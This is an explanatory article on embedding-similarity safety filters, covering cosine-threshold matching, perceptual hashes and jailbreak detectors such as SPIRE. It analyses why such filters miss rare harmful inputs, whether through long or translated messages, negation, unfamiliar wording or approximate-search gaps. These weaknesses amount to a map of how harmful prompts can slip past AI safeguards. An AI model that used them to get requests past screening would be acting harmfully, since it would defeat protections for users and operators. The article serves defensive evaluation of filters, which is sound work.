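# Embedding-similarity safety filters and their recall on rare harmful cases

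## What does an embedding-similarity safety filter do?

An embedding-similarity safety filter screens content by comparing it with previously collected examples of harmful content. A model turns each new text, image or video into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar content gets similar embeddings, so the filter flags an input when its embedding is close enough to that of a stored example. Online platforms use these filters to catch re-uploads and fast-spreading trends. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that TikTok runs for short videos. Companies that run chatbots also use these filters to screen what people type.

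The main alternative is a classifier, a model that people train on labelled data or instruct with a written policy, and that judges each input without looking up stored examples. A similarity filter is quicker to change because the operator can respond to a new kind of harm by adding a few examples to the filter's collection, the example bank, without retraining a model. However, the filter passes any input that resembles nothing in the bank, no matter how harmful it is. Rare cases are harmful inputs of a kind with few or no close examples in the bank, and recall on rare cases is the share of them that the filter catches.

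### One input, step by step

The embedding model converts a user's chatbot message into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, screened Arabic prompts with an OpenAI model that returns 3,072 numbers whatever the prompt's length. No single number has an obvious meaning, but the vector's direction matters because training has pushed texts with similar meanings towards similar directions.

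The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For an input x and a stored example b it is

$$\cos(x,b)=\frac{x\cdot b}{\|x\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by both vectors' lengths makes the result depend only on their directions. For example, if x is (3, 4) and b is (4, 3), the products add up to 24, each vector has length 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If b is (−4, 3) instead, the products cancel out and the similarity is 0, which means the directions are unrelated. Some papers use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so smaller values mean the vectors are more similar.

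The filter computes this for the entries in the bank B, keeps the highest value, and compares it with a threshold t:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } \max_{b\in B}\cos(x,b)\ \ge\ t$$

Suppose the bank holds three examples and the message scores 0.31, 0.58 and 0.86 against them. With the threshold t at 0.80, the filter flags the message because the third score is above t, but with t at 0.90 it lets the message through. The operator may block a flagged message, send it to a human reviewer or just log it. Many operators would want two thresholds, so they can block messages that score above the higher one and review those that fall between the two.

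Because the rule takes a maximum, a new entry can raise an input's score but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, a bigger bank therefore catches at least as many harmful inputs as before and also flags at least as many harmless ones. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) write in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that services that trace copied media, with millions of stored items, have to keep false matches at or below one in ten million comparisons. At that rate, a harmless input compared with a million entries would have a nearly 10% chance of matching at least one if the comparisons were independent. They aren't quite independent, since stored examples tend to cluster.

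Text encoders can cut off long inputs. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examined a commonly used encoder that ignores everything after the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). In a test where each input put a reference passage before a question and answer, the cut removed the question and answer from more than 60% of the medium-length inputs and from all the long ones. It would also remove a harmful sentence at the end of a long message before the filter could compare it with anything. The usual remedy is to split the text into chunks and embed each chunk separately. This keeps all the text, but it doesn't help if the embeddings fail to capture the relevant distinction. On the same test, where the task was to tell whether the answer agreed with the passage, nearest-neighbour comparison stayed close to chance even with chunking.

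### Other ways of scoring

Some filters use several neighbours instead of one. In k-nearest-neighbour voting, the bank holds labelled examples of both harmful and harmless inputs, and the filter flags an input when most of its k closest entries are harmful. A single stray entry therefore has less effect on the filter's decision.

AlDahoul and Zaki used an average instead of a vote. Their bank held only unsafe prompts, and their filter flagged a new prompt when its mean cosine distance to the five nearest was below 0.45 (a mean similarity above 0.55). They chose this rule because a classifier that did very well on their development data, where about four in five prompts were unsafe, did much worse on a test set that was half safe. The nearest-neighbour rule was about 85% accurate on that test set. But averaging can miss rare harmful cases. If a harmful prompt has one close relative in the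 bank, at distance 0.1, and its other four nearest neighbours are at 0.6, the mean distance is 0.5 and the prompt passes. The maximum rule would have given it a similarity of 0.9 and very likely flagged it.

A filter can also compare the input with the centre of a group of examples, the average of their vectors. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, built a detector of this kind with centres on both sides. They first fine-tuned the embedding model so that harmful and harmless texts moved apart, which by itself raised the detector's accuracy by 9 to 18 percentage points across four benchmarks. Then they grouped the harmful examples into clusters, did the same with the harmless ones, and stored the cluster centres. A new input has a distance d_h to the nearest harmful centre and d_b to the nearest harmless one, and its score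 is

$$p=\frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T}+e^{-d_b/T}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{(d_h-d_b)/T}}$$

where T sets how sharply the score reacts. The detector flags the input if p reaches a threshold.

The right-hand form shows that only the difference between the two distances matters. An input far from everything is still classified by whichever centre is slightly closer, whereas the plain maximum rule would let it pass. This could help or hurt detection of an unfamiliar kind of harm. Using centres also keeps the bank small, but averaging each cluster obscures its unusual examples.

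### Filters in use

Microsoft sells a feature close to the basic design, called rapid custom categories, in Azure AI Content Safety, its moderation service for developers. Microsoft's *Use the custom categories (rapid) API (preview)* describes the steps. The customer creates an "incident", adds a few example texts or images, deploys it, and sends new content to the service to check for matches. Customers can also list the examples and delete single ones. According to Microsoft's overview of the service, in addition to embedding search, the feature uses a lightweight classifier to match text and a lightweight object-tracking model to match images.

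The selling point of these filters is that they are quick to deploy. In *Announcing Custom Categories Public Preview in Azure AI Content Safety*, published when Microsoft announced the feature in May 2024, Han (2024) wrote that a new filter takes around an hour to deploy for text and a few minutes for images. Microsoft's "standard" custom categories handle only text and train a model on at least 50 examples, which can take several hours. Its blocklists don't need such examples, but they match only exact wording. When an embedding-similarity filter has only a handful of examples in its bank, what it catches depends almost entirely on how wide a range of content falls within the threshold around each one.

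SPIRE, a product of the security company ActiveFence, checks prompts for attempts to make a chatbot ignore its instructions or safety rules. The only description of it here is the company's own, ActiveFence's *SPIRE* (2025). Its bank holds short fragments of known attacks, stored as vectors of 1,024 numbers. One language model picks out the risky parts of an attack prompt, a second model scores each part, and only those above a strict confidence level enter the bank. The bank leaves out phrases that also appear in innocent writing, which is a sensible precaution under the maximum rule because a single vague entry could flag many harmless prompts.

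SPIRE first runs a plain text search on an incoming prompt for exact copies of known fragments. It then splits the prompt into chunks, embeds each chunk and looks up the nearest fragment. A high similarity flags the prompt at once, and a low one counts as no match. For scores in between, a slower model reads the chunk and the fragment together and confirms or rejects the match.

ActiveFence reports that SPIRE caught every test prompt that contained an exact known fragment, 81.7% of those with a similar fragment and on average 72.3% of those with a translated one, while flagging 0.5% of harmless prompts. All of these attacks were variants of examples in the bank, so the figures are good evidence of how well SPIRE catches such variants but not of how well it catches unrelated attacks. On a separate test set, recall rose from 17% to 60% after ActiveFence updated the bank with the set's own training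 data. This proves, as the company says, that the bank can patch blind spots quickly. But the 17% is the better guide to recall on unfamiliar attacks, and SPIRE still missed 40% of attacks after the update. ActiveFence uses the phrase "zero-day defense" to mean a response within minutes of an attack's discovery, so the phrase does not imply that SPIRE catches attacks before they are discovered.

Similarity matching is older for images. Microsoft and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse. It computes a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when someone slightly alters the file. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, gives a simplified example of such a hash. The method turns a picture grey, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and writes 1 for each square that is brighter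 than the average and 0 for each that is darker. The hash of Ofcom's sample picture is 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. If someone shrinks the picture or saves it in another format, nearly every square stays on the same side of the average.

To compare two hashes, the filter counts the bits that differ, a number known as the Hamming distance. It reverses the rule above and flags an image if its smallest distance to any stored hash is at or below a limit. PDQ, the hash function that Meta (then Facebook) released as open source in 2019, produces 256-bit hashes. The hashes of two unrelated images differ by chance in about 128 bits, and PDQ's developers suggested 30 or fewer as a good sign of a match. *Similarity at scale* (Cole, 2026) reproduces an illustration in which heavy compression changes 2 bits of a picture's hash, shrinking changes 10 and trimming ten pixels changes 18, while a quite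 different picture is 120 bits away. When PDQ was released, Davis and Rosen (2019) stressed in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* that companies can share hashes without sharing the images.

Soon after the release, Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested PDQ on 225,887 images from ten Australian police investigations. They altered each image and checked whether its hash still matched the original's. After a change of file format, 99.96% still matched. Just over half failed to match when a large opaque logo was added in the corner, and cropping away less than 5% of the picture was enough to push the distance between the hashes past the matching limit. Learned embeddings have since replaced such hashes for some of this work. In the 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, the best copy-detection models recognised 75.5%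 of altered images at a strict rate of one false match in ten million comparisons.

Hashes and general-purpose embeddings also differ in what they treat as similar. Ofcom, which in May 2026 decided to recommend hash matching against intimate image abuse, points out that two similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not, because the hash records the layout of light and dark. *MONET* (2026), which presents a large image collection for training image generators, reports unrelated pictures whose hashes differed by one bit because their colours and rough composition were alike. A general-purpose image embedding captures more of what the picture shows, so it has some chance of recognising a new picture of a known subject. Hash matching has essentially no chance of doing so, and *CaseLinker* (2026) notes that the hash-matching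 systems used to look for child abuse images cannot detect material that nobody has hashed yet.

### Counting hits and misses

Percentages like the ones above are easy to mix up, so the following example uses a single set of counts. The counts are invented and cover one day at a filter that screens 100,000 inputs.

| Inputs | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, common kinds | 156 | 24 | 180 |
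| Harmful, rare kinds | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Harmless | 499 | 99,301 | 99,800 |
| All | 659 | 99,341 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all inputs that are harmful, here 200 of 100,000, or 0.2%. Detection recall is the share of harmful inputs that the filter flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 499 of 99,800, or 0.5%, which is the same rate that ActiveFence reports for SPIRE. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, here only 160 of 659, or about 24%.

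So a filter that wrongly flags one harmless input in 200 still produces three false alarms for every real catch, because harmless inputs are so much more numerous. If the base rate were a tenth as high and nothing else changed, the filter would catch 16 harmful inputs among roughly 516 flags, a precision of 3%. Reviewers who face that many false alarms have good reason to ask for a higher threshold, which can only lower detection recall.

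The 80% overall recall also combines very different rates for common and rare kinds of harm. The filter catches 87% of the common kinds but only 20% of the rare ones. Because the rare kinds make up only 20 of the 200 harmful inputs, overall recall would still be 78% if the filter missed all of them.

Benchmarks of vector databases report a different quantity, search recall, which is the share of an input's true nearest neighbours in the bank that the search returns. If the search returns nine of an input's ten closest entries, search recall is 90%, regardless of whether the input was harmful or was flagged. *yume-pdq*, a software library for matching PDQ hashes, comes with a guarantee of "100% recall", but this covers only the matching. A platform using the library could still miss most harmful images. Search recall could have been 100% for all 16 rare inputs that the filter missed in the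 table, because the search can return the right neighbours even when the nearest of them is too far away to reach the threshold.

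## Why are rare harmful cases missed more often than common ones?

A similarity filter catches a harmful input only if three things go right. The bank must hold an example close enough to the input to reach the threshold, a condition known as coverage. The search must then return that example, which isn't certain if the filter saves time by looking through only part of the bank. Finally, the similarity must still reach the threshold if the filter computes it from compressed vectors, which take fewer bits to store and are slightly inaccurate. Write C for coverage, S for a successful search and Z for a score that survives compression. Then

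$$\text{detection recall}=P(C)\times P(S\mid C)\times P(Z\mid C,S)$$

The vertical bars mean "given", so P(S | C) is the chance that the search succeeds for a harmful input that the bank covers. The formula ignores harmful inputs that the filter catches only because a compression error raises their scores above the threshold.

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Common cases | Rare cases |
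|---|---|---|
| A stored example lies within the threshold | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| The search returns it | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Its score survives compression | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Detection recall (the product) | 0.92 | 0.28 |

If 2% of harmful inputs are rare cases, and the filter's recall is 0.92 on common cases and 0.28 on rare ones, its overall recall is 0.98 × 0.92 + 0.02 × 0.28, or about 0.91. Overall recall is therefore high even though the filter misses 72% of rare cases.

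Most of the rare harmful inputs that the filter misses have no stored example close enough to match. Out of 200 rare inputs, 120 have no such example. The search misses 16 of the other 80, compression causes the filter to miss about 8 of the remaining 64, and the filter flags 56. With a perfect search and no compression, it would flag 80, or only 40%. Search and compression cause the filter to miss a larger share of rare inputs than common ones because a common input usually has several examples within the threshold, and finding any one of them is enough, while a rare input may have only one that barely qualifies.

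### How much one example covers

Filters catch common harms more often because people have already collected many variants of them, and the regions of embedding space around those variants overlap. A new kind of harm can fall outside every region. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.80, a stored example covers every direction within about 37 degrees of its own. On a globe, that would be a tenth of the surface, but in 1,024 dimensions, the length of the vectors in ActiveFence's bank, it is less than one part in 10²⁰⁰ of all directions. This fraction exaggerates the problem because real texts occupy a small part of the space, but no bank is large enough to cover the whole space.

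Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct measurement in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*. They built a bank of 13,811 English jailbreak prompts (prompts meant to make a chatbot break its safety rules) and screened inputs against it with the maximum rule. They tested this on four public datasets, in English and in machine translation, with false positives held to about 1%.

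| Test set | Recall in English | Recall in Russian, Chinese and Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the dataset that supplied the bank | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| A second set of template-like attack prompts | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench, 200 prompts on varied behaviours | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, a broad content-safety dataset | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The same filter, with the same bank, caught more than nine in ten English attacks on one dataset and about one in thirty on another, Aegis. The Aegis prompts cover many kinds of harm and often don't follow the familiar jailbreak templates, so most of them are rare relative to what is in the bank, even though they aren't unusual in the world.

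The top row is more surprising because recall was only about a quarter even though the test prompts came from the same source as the bank. The likely reason is that this dataset's harmless prompts also resemble the stored attacks, so the threshold had to be high. At a threshold of 0.79, the filter caught 27% of the English attacks and flagged 1.3% of the harmless prompts. At 0.725, it caught 78% and flagged 28%. The operator's choice of how large a region to set around each example is therefore limited by how close the harmless traffic comes. For Aegis, lowering the threshold from 0.78 to about 0.62 raised recall from 5% to only 50%, and the filter then flagged 29% of harmless prompts.

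*Latent Guard* (2024), an older filter for image generators, shows a similar pattern. It stores embeddings of forbidden concepts and blocks any prompt whose embedding is close to one of them. In *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization*, Maljkovic, Briglia and colleagues (2026) tested it on five collections of harmful prompts that nobody had altered to evade filters. Its recall ranged from 35% to 81%, and it wrongly blocked 16% of ordinary image captions.

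Measuring a conversation's distance from the training examples can help an operator find gaps in the training data. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that Sangfor runs in production. Harmful requests with unremarkable wording on topics absent from the training data are among the threats that most often get past it. To find them, the system computes each conversation's mean cosine distance to its 10 nearest training examples and sets aside conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training examples' own distances. A high score shows only that a conversation is unfamiliar, so a separate check is needed to decide whether it is harmful.

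### A lone match can be outvoted

Coverage is enough under the maximum rule, but not when a filter combines several neighbours. Averaging distances can let through an input with one very close match, as AlDahoul and Zaki's rule would. Voting can do the same. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (2023) used a weighted vote, in which each of the K nearest memes counts as +1 if hateful and −1 if harmless, multiplied by its similarity s to the new meme:

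$$\hat y=\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar y_k\,s_k\right)$$

The function σ turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 at a sum of zero. Suppose a new meme's nearest neighbour is hateful, at a similarity of 0.95, and the next four are harmless, at 0.60 each. The sum is 0.95 − 2.40 = −1.45, the score is 0.19, and the meme passes. It would pass however similar it was to the hateful neighbour, because cosine similarity can't exceed 1 and the four harmless similarities add up to 2.40.

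With a plain majority vote among five neighbours, a kind of harm with only two stored examples can't get the three votes it needs without harmful examples of other kinds. Operators accept this because voting prevents a single bad entry from deciding the result and only slightly reduces recall on common harms. According to the paper, voting performs reasonably only when training has already separated hateful memes from harmless ones in the embedding space. Rare kinds are the least likely to have been separated this way.

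### When the embedding is in the wrong place

Even when the bank holds an example of the right kind, the embedding model can also cause a miss by placing the harmful input far from that example or placing harmless inputs between them.

Rare harmful cases are missed more often partly because general-purpose embeddings largely track topic, while a filter needs to detect intent. A question about breaking into someone's email account and a question about protecting one's own share most of their vocabulary. If the harmless question scores 0.85 against a stored attack, the operator has to set the threshold above 0.85 or accept the false alarm. A higher threshold also shrinks the region around every other stored example, including the only example of a rare harm. A request with the same intent on a different topic may score far too low to be flagged.

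*The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) deliberately built this difficulty into a dataset. The dataset pairs many of its hateful memes with a "benign confounder", the same meme with just enough of the text or the image replaced to make it harmless. The two versions share either their text or their image, so a model that looks at only the text or only the image will do badly.

Training can make embeddings reflect intent more and topic less. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) tested detectors that had to infer the aim behind a group of questions, aided by retrieved examples. A small embedding model trained to match intent led to higher recall on harmful cases than much larger general-purpose embedding models, with every detector and every number of retrieved examples tested.

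Negation is another weak spot. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a headline about a polar bear study and obesity with a paraphrase and with its own negation. Most of the embedding models tested failed to rate the paraphrase as the closer of the two. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) looked at why this happens in models that embed images and text together. Putting "not" in front of a concept moved the text's embedding by 31% of its length, and in a fairly consistent direction, so the information is there. The similarity score just makes little use of it. If the two vectors have equal length, a move of that size leaves a cosine similarity of

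$$1-\frac{0.31^2}{2}\approx 0.95$$

which is higher than any threshold mentioned so far. A warning against doing something dangerous can therefore match a stored instruction to do it. In a bank that holds only harmful examples, this mostly produces false alarms. In a bank with both labels it can also produce misses, because a harmful sentence may sit right beside the harmless sentence that it negates and lose the vote. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trains text embeddings to handle negation better. One of its tests asks a model to rank a pair of texts correctly for two queries that differ in this way, so guessing gets 25%.

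Length causes trouble even when the encoder reads the whole text. Suppose a model simply averaged the vectors of a text's n sentences, each of length 1. One sentence is harmful and has a similarity of 0.9 to a stored example. The others are unrelated to the example, to the harmful sentence and to each other. The similarity of the whole text to the example is then

$$\cos=\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{n}}$$

One extra sentence lowers the similarity to 0.64, and eight lower it to 0.30. Real models combine sentences in more complicated ways, so the formula is only a guide to the direction of the effect.

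*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in embedding-based search models, using 250 questions that each had one sentence containing the answer. The models scored that sentence higher on its own than with the rest of its document attached, and higher at the start of a document than further down. The hardest test compared a text that had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences with a short text that repeated the name in the question but didn't answer it. The eight models scored the text with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8% of pairs. The study tested search rather than harm filtering, but a harmful request buried in a long, innocent message is a similar case.

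*PosIR* (2026) followed with a benchmark that separates the effect of a text's length from the effect of the relevant passage's position. Models that did well on short texts often did much worse on longer ones. Bias toward passages in certain positions was widespread, appeared across languages and grew with text length.

Easy tests can hide a filter's weakness in poorly covered languages. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained a detector on English prompts and tested it in other languages using AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. When the harmless prompts were obviously harmless, the detector scored 0.977 in Amharic and 0.991 in Swahili. When they resembled harmful ones, it scored 0.561 and 0.786. The French score fell only from 1.000 to 0.993. The detector read a language model's internal activations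 rather than stored embeddings, so the figures don't carry over directly, but a filter that compares Amharic inputs with a bank of English examples relies on the same kind of transfer between languages.

The results of Alanova and colleagues only partly fit this. Translation lowered their filter's recall by 4 to 13 points on the template-like attacks, but not on Aegis, where recall was already close to zero in English. Recall also depended on the embedding model. On one set of machine-translated Chinese prompts, one multilingual model caught 21.6% of attacks and another 4.8%, although their AUROC scores were fairly close, at 0.78 and 0.73. AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, so it is a poor guide to recall at the strict threshold an operator will use.

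### Storing permitted inputs instead

One way to handle unfamiliar harms that fall outside the bank is to store what is allowed and refuse the rest. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026) tried this in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, for a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export control, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. They wanted to block both dangerous prompts and harmless ones unrelated to the service, since each answer costs money.

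One filter averages the embeddings of 86 permitted questions and refuses any question whose cosine similarity to that average is below a threshold. Researchers compared it with a support vector machine, a classifier that learned a flat boundary between the 86 permitted questions and 86 unwanted ones. They tested both with five embedding models.

With the strongest embedding model, the centre filter refused at least 98.5% of unwanted questions disguised to look relevant, while the support vector machine refused as little as 51%. With the other four embedding models, the support vector machine mostly did better. The study's conclusion that the centre filter is more robust therefore rests on one model, and I would be wary of choosing a design on this evidence without testing it on the embedding model that will be used.

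To test transfer between languages, Rzepka and colleagues translated 34 unwanted questions into English and ran them through the filters, which had been built using only Japanese examples.

| Embedding model | Centre filter refused | Support vector machine refused |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese BERT | 34 of 34 | 34 of 34 |
| Japanese-English Sentence-BERT | 27 of 34 | 33 of 34 |
| Multilingual E5 | 34 of 34 | 33 of 34 |
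| BGE-M3 | 28 of 34 | 33 of 34 |
| BGE Gemma 2 | 34 of 34 | 34 of 34 |

A filter that refused everything in English would also score 34 out of 34. One of the perfect scores belongs to a model trained only on Japanese, which may well place any English sentence far from a Japanese centre, whatever the sentence means. The study reports no false positive rate, so it is unclear whether a legitimate question in English would have got through.

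Maljkovic and colleagues applied the same idea to image prompts. Their detector learns a single number, the radius of a region that holds most harmless prompts, and flags any prompt outside it. On harmful prompts from the same collection as its harmless training prompts, it caught 98%, while Latent Guard caught 52%. On harmful prompts from another source, it caught 66% and Latent Guard caught 35%. It wrongly flagged only 1% of ordinary captions, but on one paired dataset about a third of its flags were false alarms.

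If a filter stores harmless examples instead of harmful ones, gaps in its coverage cause it to wrongly flag unusual harmless inputs rather than miss unusual harmful ones. This may suit an export-control helpdesk, where the permitted questions are much alike, but it suits a general chatbot less well because users ask about a wide range of subjects.

### Do embeddings have too few dimensions?

There is also a mathematical argument that single-vector search has built-in limits. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions d an embedding needs if, for every possible set of k documents out of n, some query must return exactly that set. They required each document in the set to beat every document outside it by a score gap of at least 2γ. Their result is

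$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}\quad\text{so}\quad d\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

In the proof, two queries that return different sets must rank at least one pair of documents in opposite orders, each by the full gap, so their vectors are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap. They all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them. Each possible set has its own ball, so this is also the maximum number of sets.

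For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the bound is 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000, which is more than many embedding models have. But a filter under the maximum rule needs only one harmful example above the threshold, not any particular set. With k = 1, the formula gives a bound of only 6 dimensions for a million entries and 9 for a billion.

A lower bound doesn't prove that so few dimensions are enough, but other results suggest that they are. Weller and colleagues note that about 2k dimensions suffice if the gap can be arbitrarily small, though that would require unlimited numerical precision. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a gap close to the best possible can be achieved with a number of dimensions proportional to k log n. For a filter that needs one match (k = 1),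 doubling the bank size n therefore adds only a constant number of dimensions.

A real model may still not put the vectors in the right places. Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of what people like and questions such as who likes a certain food. Two descriptions answer each question. The embedding models they tested found fewer than 20% of the right descriptions in their top 100 results, while an old keyword-matching method found over 90%. A reduced version with 46 descriptions can fit into 12 dimensions when a computer adjusts the vectors directly, yet models with thousands of dimensions couldn't solve it.

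In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separated the two possible causes by keeping the stored document vectors fixed and calculating the best query vector for each question directly. These ideal query vectors could reach at least 95% recall on nearly all of 20 datasets, while the ones that models produced rarely got above 50%. Fine-tuning mostly helped the models on their training questions. On a benchmark that requires reasoning, one model reached 98% recall on the questions it had trained on and 25% on new ones.

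The theorem is therefore weak evidence of a problem for harm filters, and the learning results are stronger. The embedding space can represent a rare harmful input close to the right stored example, but the model has to learn to place it there, and it was trained on few inputs of that kind.

### What widens coverage, and what it costs

The obvious remedy is to add more examples to the bank. Alanova and colleagues tested this by running their filter with a random quarter of the bank and then with all of it, on prompts from the same dataset as the bank. The translations here are from one of their two translation systems.

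| Language | Recall, quarter bank | Recall, full bank | False positives, quarter bank | False positives, full bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.8% | 98.1% | 63.2% | 80.1% |
| Russian | 64.5% | 81.6% | 23.2% | 43.9% |
| Chinese | 62.0% | 78.0% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Arabic | 52.0% | 69.9% | 15.6% | 29.0% |

The false positive rates are far too high for practical use, but the effect of the extra examples differed by language. In Arabic, where coverage was poor, they added 18 points of recall and 13 points of false positives. In English, where coverage was already good, they added 3 points of recall and 17 points of false positives. Once the bank covers a kind of harm well, more examples of the same kind add little recall and many false positives. An operator who wants to catch rare cases would do better to look for examples unlike those already in the bank, and to test each against harmless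 traffic before adding it.

Chunking addresses dilution. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) gives some theoretical support for using several vectors per text. It constructs search tasks that a modest number of vectors per text can represent but for which a single vector would have to be exponentially large. But every chunk is another chance of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless chunks, and these errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, of harmless texts with 20 chunks. Lowering that to 0.5% per text would take a stricter threshold, which loses some of the recall that chunking gained. Chunking can also separate two sentences that are harmful only together.

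Training the embeddings on harm labels, as TikTok does, is meant to keep the filter from confusing topic with intent. It can help a good deal, as it did for Qiu and Li's detector, and it can improve recall without adding false positives because it separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. But labels are plentiful for common harms and scarce for rare ones, and the gap that Wikum and colleagues found between training questions and new ones suggests that the benefit may not extend to kinds of harm absent from the labels. If the harmless examples in the training data are all obviously harmless, the model can also learn to treat a sensitive topic as harmful in itself, and the filter will then flag anyone who asks about overdoses, including nurses.

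## What does approximate search miss?

Exact search compares an input with every entry in the bank, so it always finds the closest one. Approximate search checks only some of the entries, which it selects using an index that the operator builds in advance. Under the maximum rule, skipping entries can lower an input's score but never raise it. Approximate search can therefore make the filter miss more harmful inputs without adding false alarms, so an operator who watches only the false alarms won't notice.

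### When exact search is enough

Many filters don't need an index because exact search is fast enough. At 4 bytes per number, a bank of 100,000 vectors with 768 numbers each takes up about 307 MB, and comparing one input with all of them requires about 77 million multiplications. Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, timed exact search with FAISS, a widely used open-source library. A single processor thread searched 260,000 vectors of 100 numbers each in 2.22 milliseconds and 5.07 million in 46.9 milliseconds. Search time grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data, so the 307 MB bank should take about 7 milliseconds, and the 13,811 jailbreak prompts in Alanova and colleagues' bank about one. The embedding model will probably take longer than that to process the message.

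A message split into 20 chunks needs 20 searches, and heavy traffic adds more. At some point the bank also becomes too big for exact search. A bank of 300 million vectors with 768 numbers each takes up 922 GB, and one exact search of it takes 230 billion multiplications. In Loh and Lee's tests on 100 million shorter vectors, an exact search took about a second on one thread. With 32 threads and queries in batches, their server completed only 8 to 12 searches a second. A platform that receives 10,000 uploads a second would need about a thousand such servers, so it practically has to use an index.

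### How an index can pass over the right entry

One common kind of index is a graph, in which each entry has links to a limited number of others. Malkov and Yashunin (2016), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search using Hierarchical Navigable Small World*, introduced HNSW, a graph index that many vector databases now use. It arranges the entries in layers. The bottom layer holds all of them, and each layer above holds a much smaller random selection, so its links cover longer distances. A search goes as follows:

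1. Start at a fixed entry in the top layer.
2. Move to the linked entry that is closest to the input, and repeat until no link leads any closer.
3. Drop to the next layer and carry on from the same entry.
4. In the bottom layer, keep a list of the closest entries found so far, up to a set number called ef. Follow the links of the closest entry whose links the search hasn't yet followed, and update the list.
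5. Stop when the closest entry still to be followed is farther from the input than the last one on a full list.

The search can lose a match in the last step. Suppose ef is 2, and the search enters the bottom layer at entry A, which has a similarity of 0.50 to the input. A links to B at 0.60, D at 0.55 and C at 0.30. B and D fill the list, so C is left out. If B and D have no links to anything closer, the search stops. It never reaches a stored attack with a similarity of 0.95, because C is the only one of these entries that links to it. With ef at 4, the list would have had room for C, and the search would have found the attack.

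Longer lists make this less likely but slow down every search. They also don't help if the graph has no route to the entry. HNSW trims an entry's links when it has too many, which can leave a neighbour with outgoing links but few or no incoming ones. In one of Loh and Lee's tests, with queries drawn from the data, about 4% of the queries were unreachable in the graph. An example of a rare harm seems more exposed to this than an example in a crowded region, because fewer entries are likely to link to it. Malkov and Yashunin partly guard against the problem with a rule that favours links in different directions, so that a group of similar entries keeps some links to other groups.

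DiskANN is a graph index originally designed for collections on disk. It also searches by following links greedily and keeping a list of the best entries found so far, so it too can stop in the wrong region.

The other main kind of index divides the bank into partitions, usually by clustering. IVF (inverted file) stores the centre of each partition. A search compares the input with all the centres, picks the few closest, and then compares the input with every entry in those partitions. ScaNN works similarly, but compares compressed vectors first and re-ranks the best candidates using the originals.

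A partition index misses a match that lies in a partition it doesn't search. Suppose a stored attack scores 0.31 for similarity to one partition's centre and 0.30 to another's, so it is stored in the first partition. A new variant of the attack might score 0.30 and 0.32 against the same centres. If the index searches only one partition, it picks the second and misses the stored attack, even if the two texts are very similar. Such misses are more likely for an unusual example, which may be about equally far from several centres, than for one in the middle of a cluster.

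*Towards Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared what HNSW and IVF indexes return when a search goes badly, defined as finding three or fewer of the ten nearest entries. On a collection of 10 million images, over 41% of what HNSW returned in these cases was outside the true top 100, compared with under 2% for IVF. The HNSW searches had ended up in a different part of the space, while the IVF searches had reached roughly the right part but missed some of the entries there.

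A common remedy is to ask for more results, say 100, and re-rank them, but re-ranking can only reorder what the search has returned. Wang and colleagues found that, with HNSW at typical settings, the search still missed the closest entry in over half of the severe failures.

### What an average recall of 0.9 can hide

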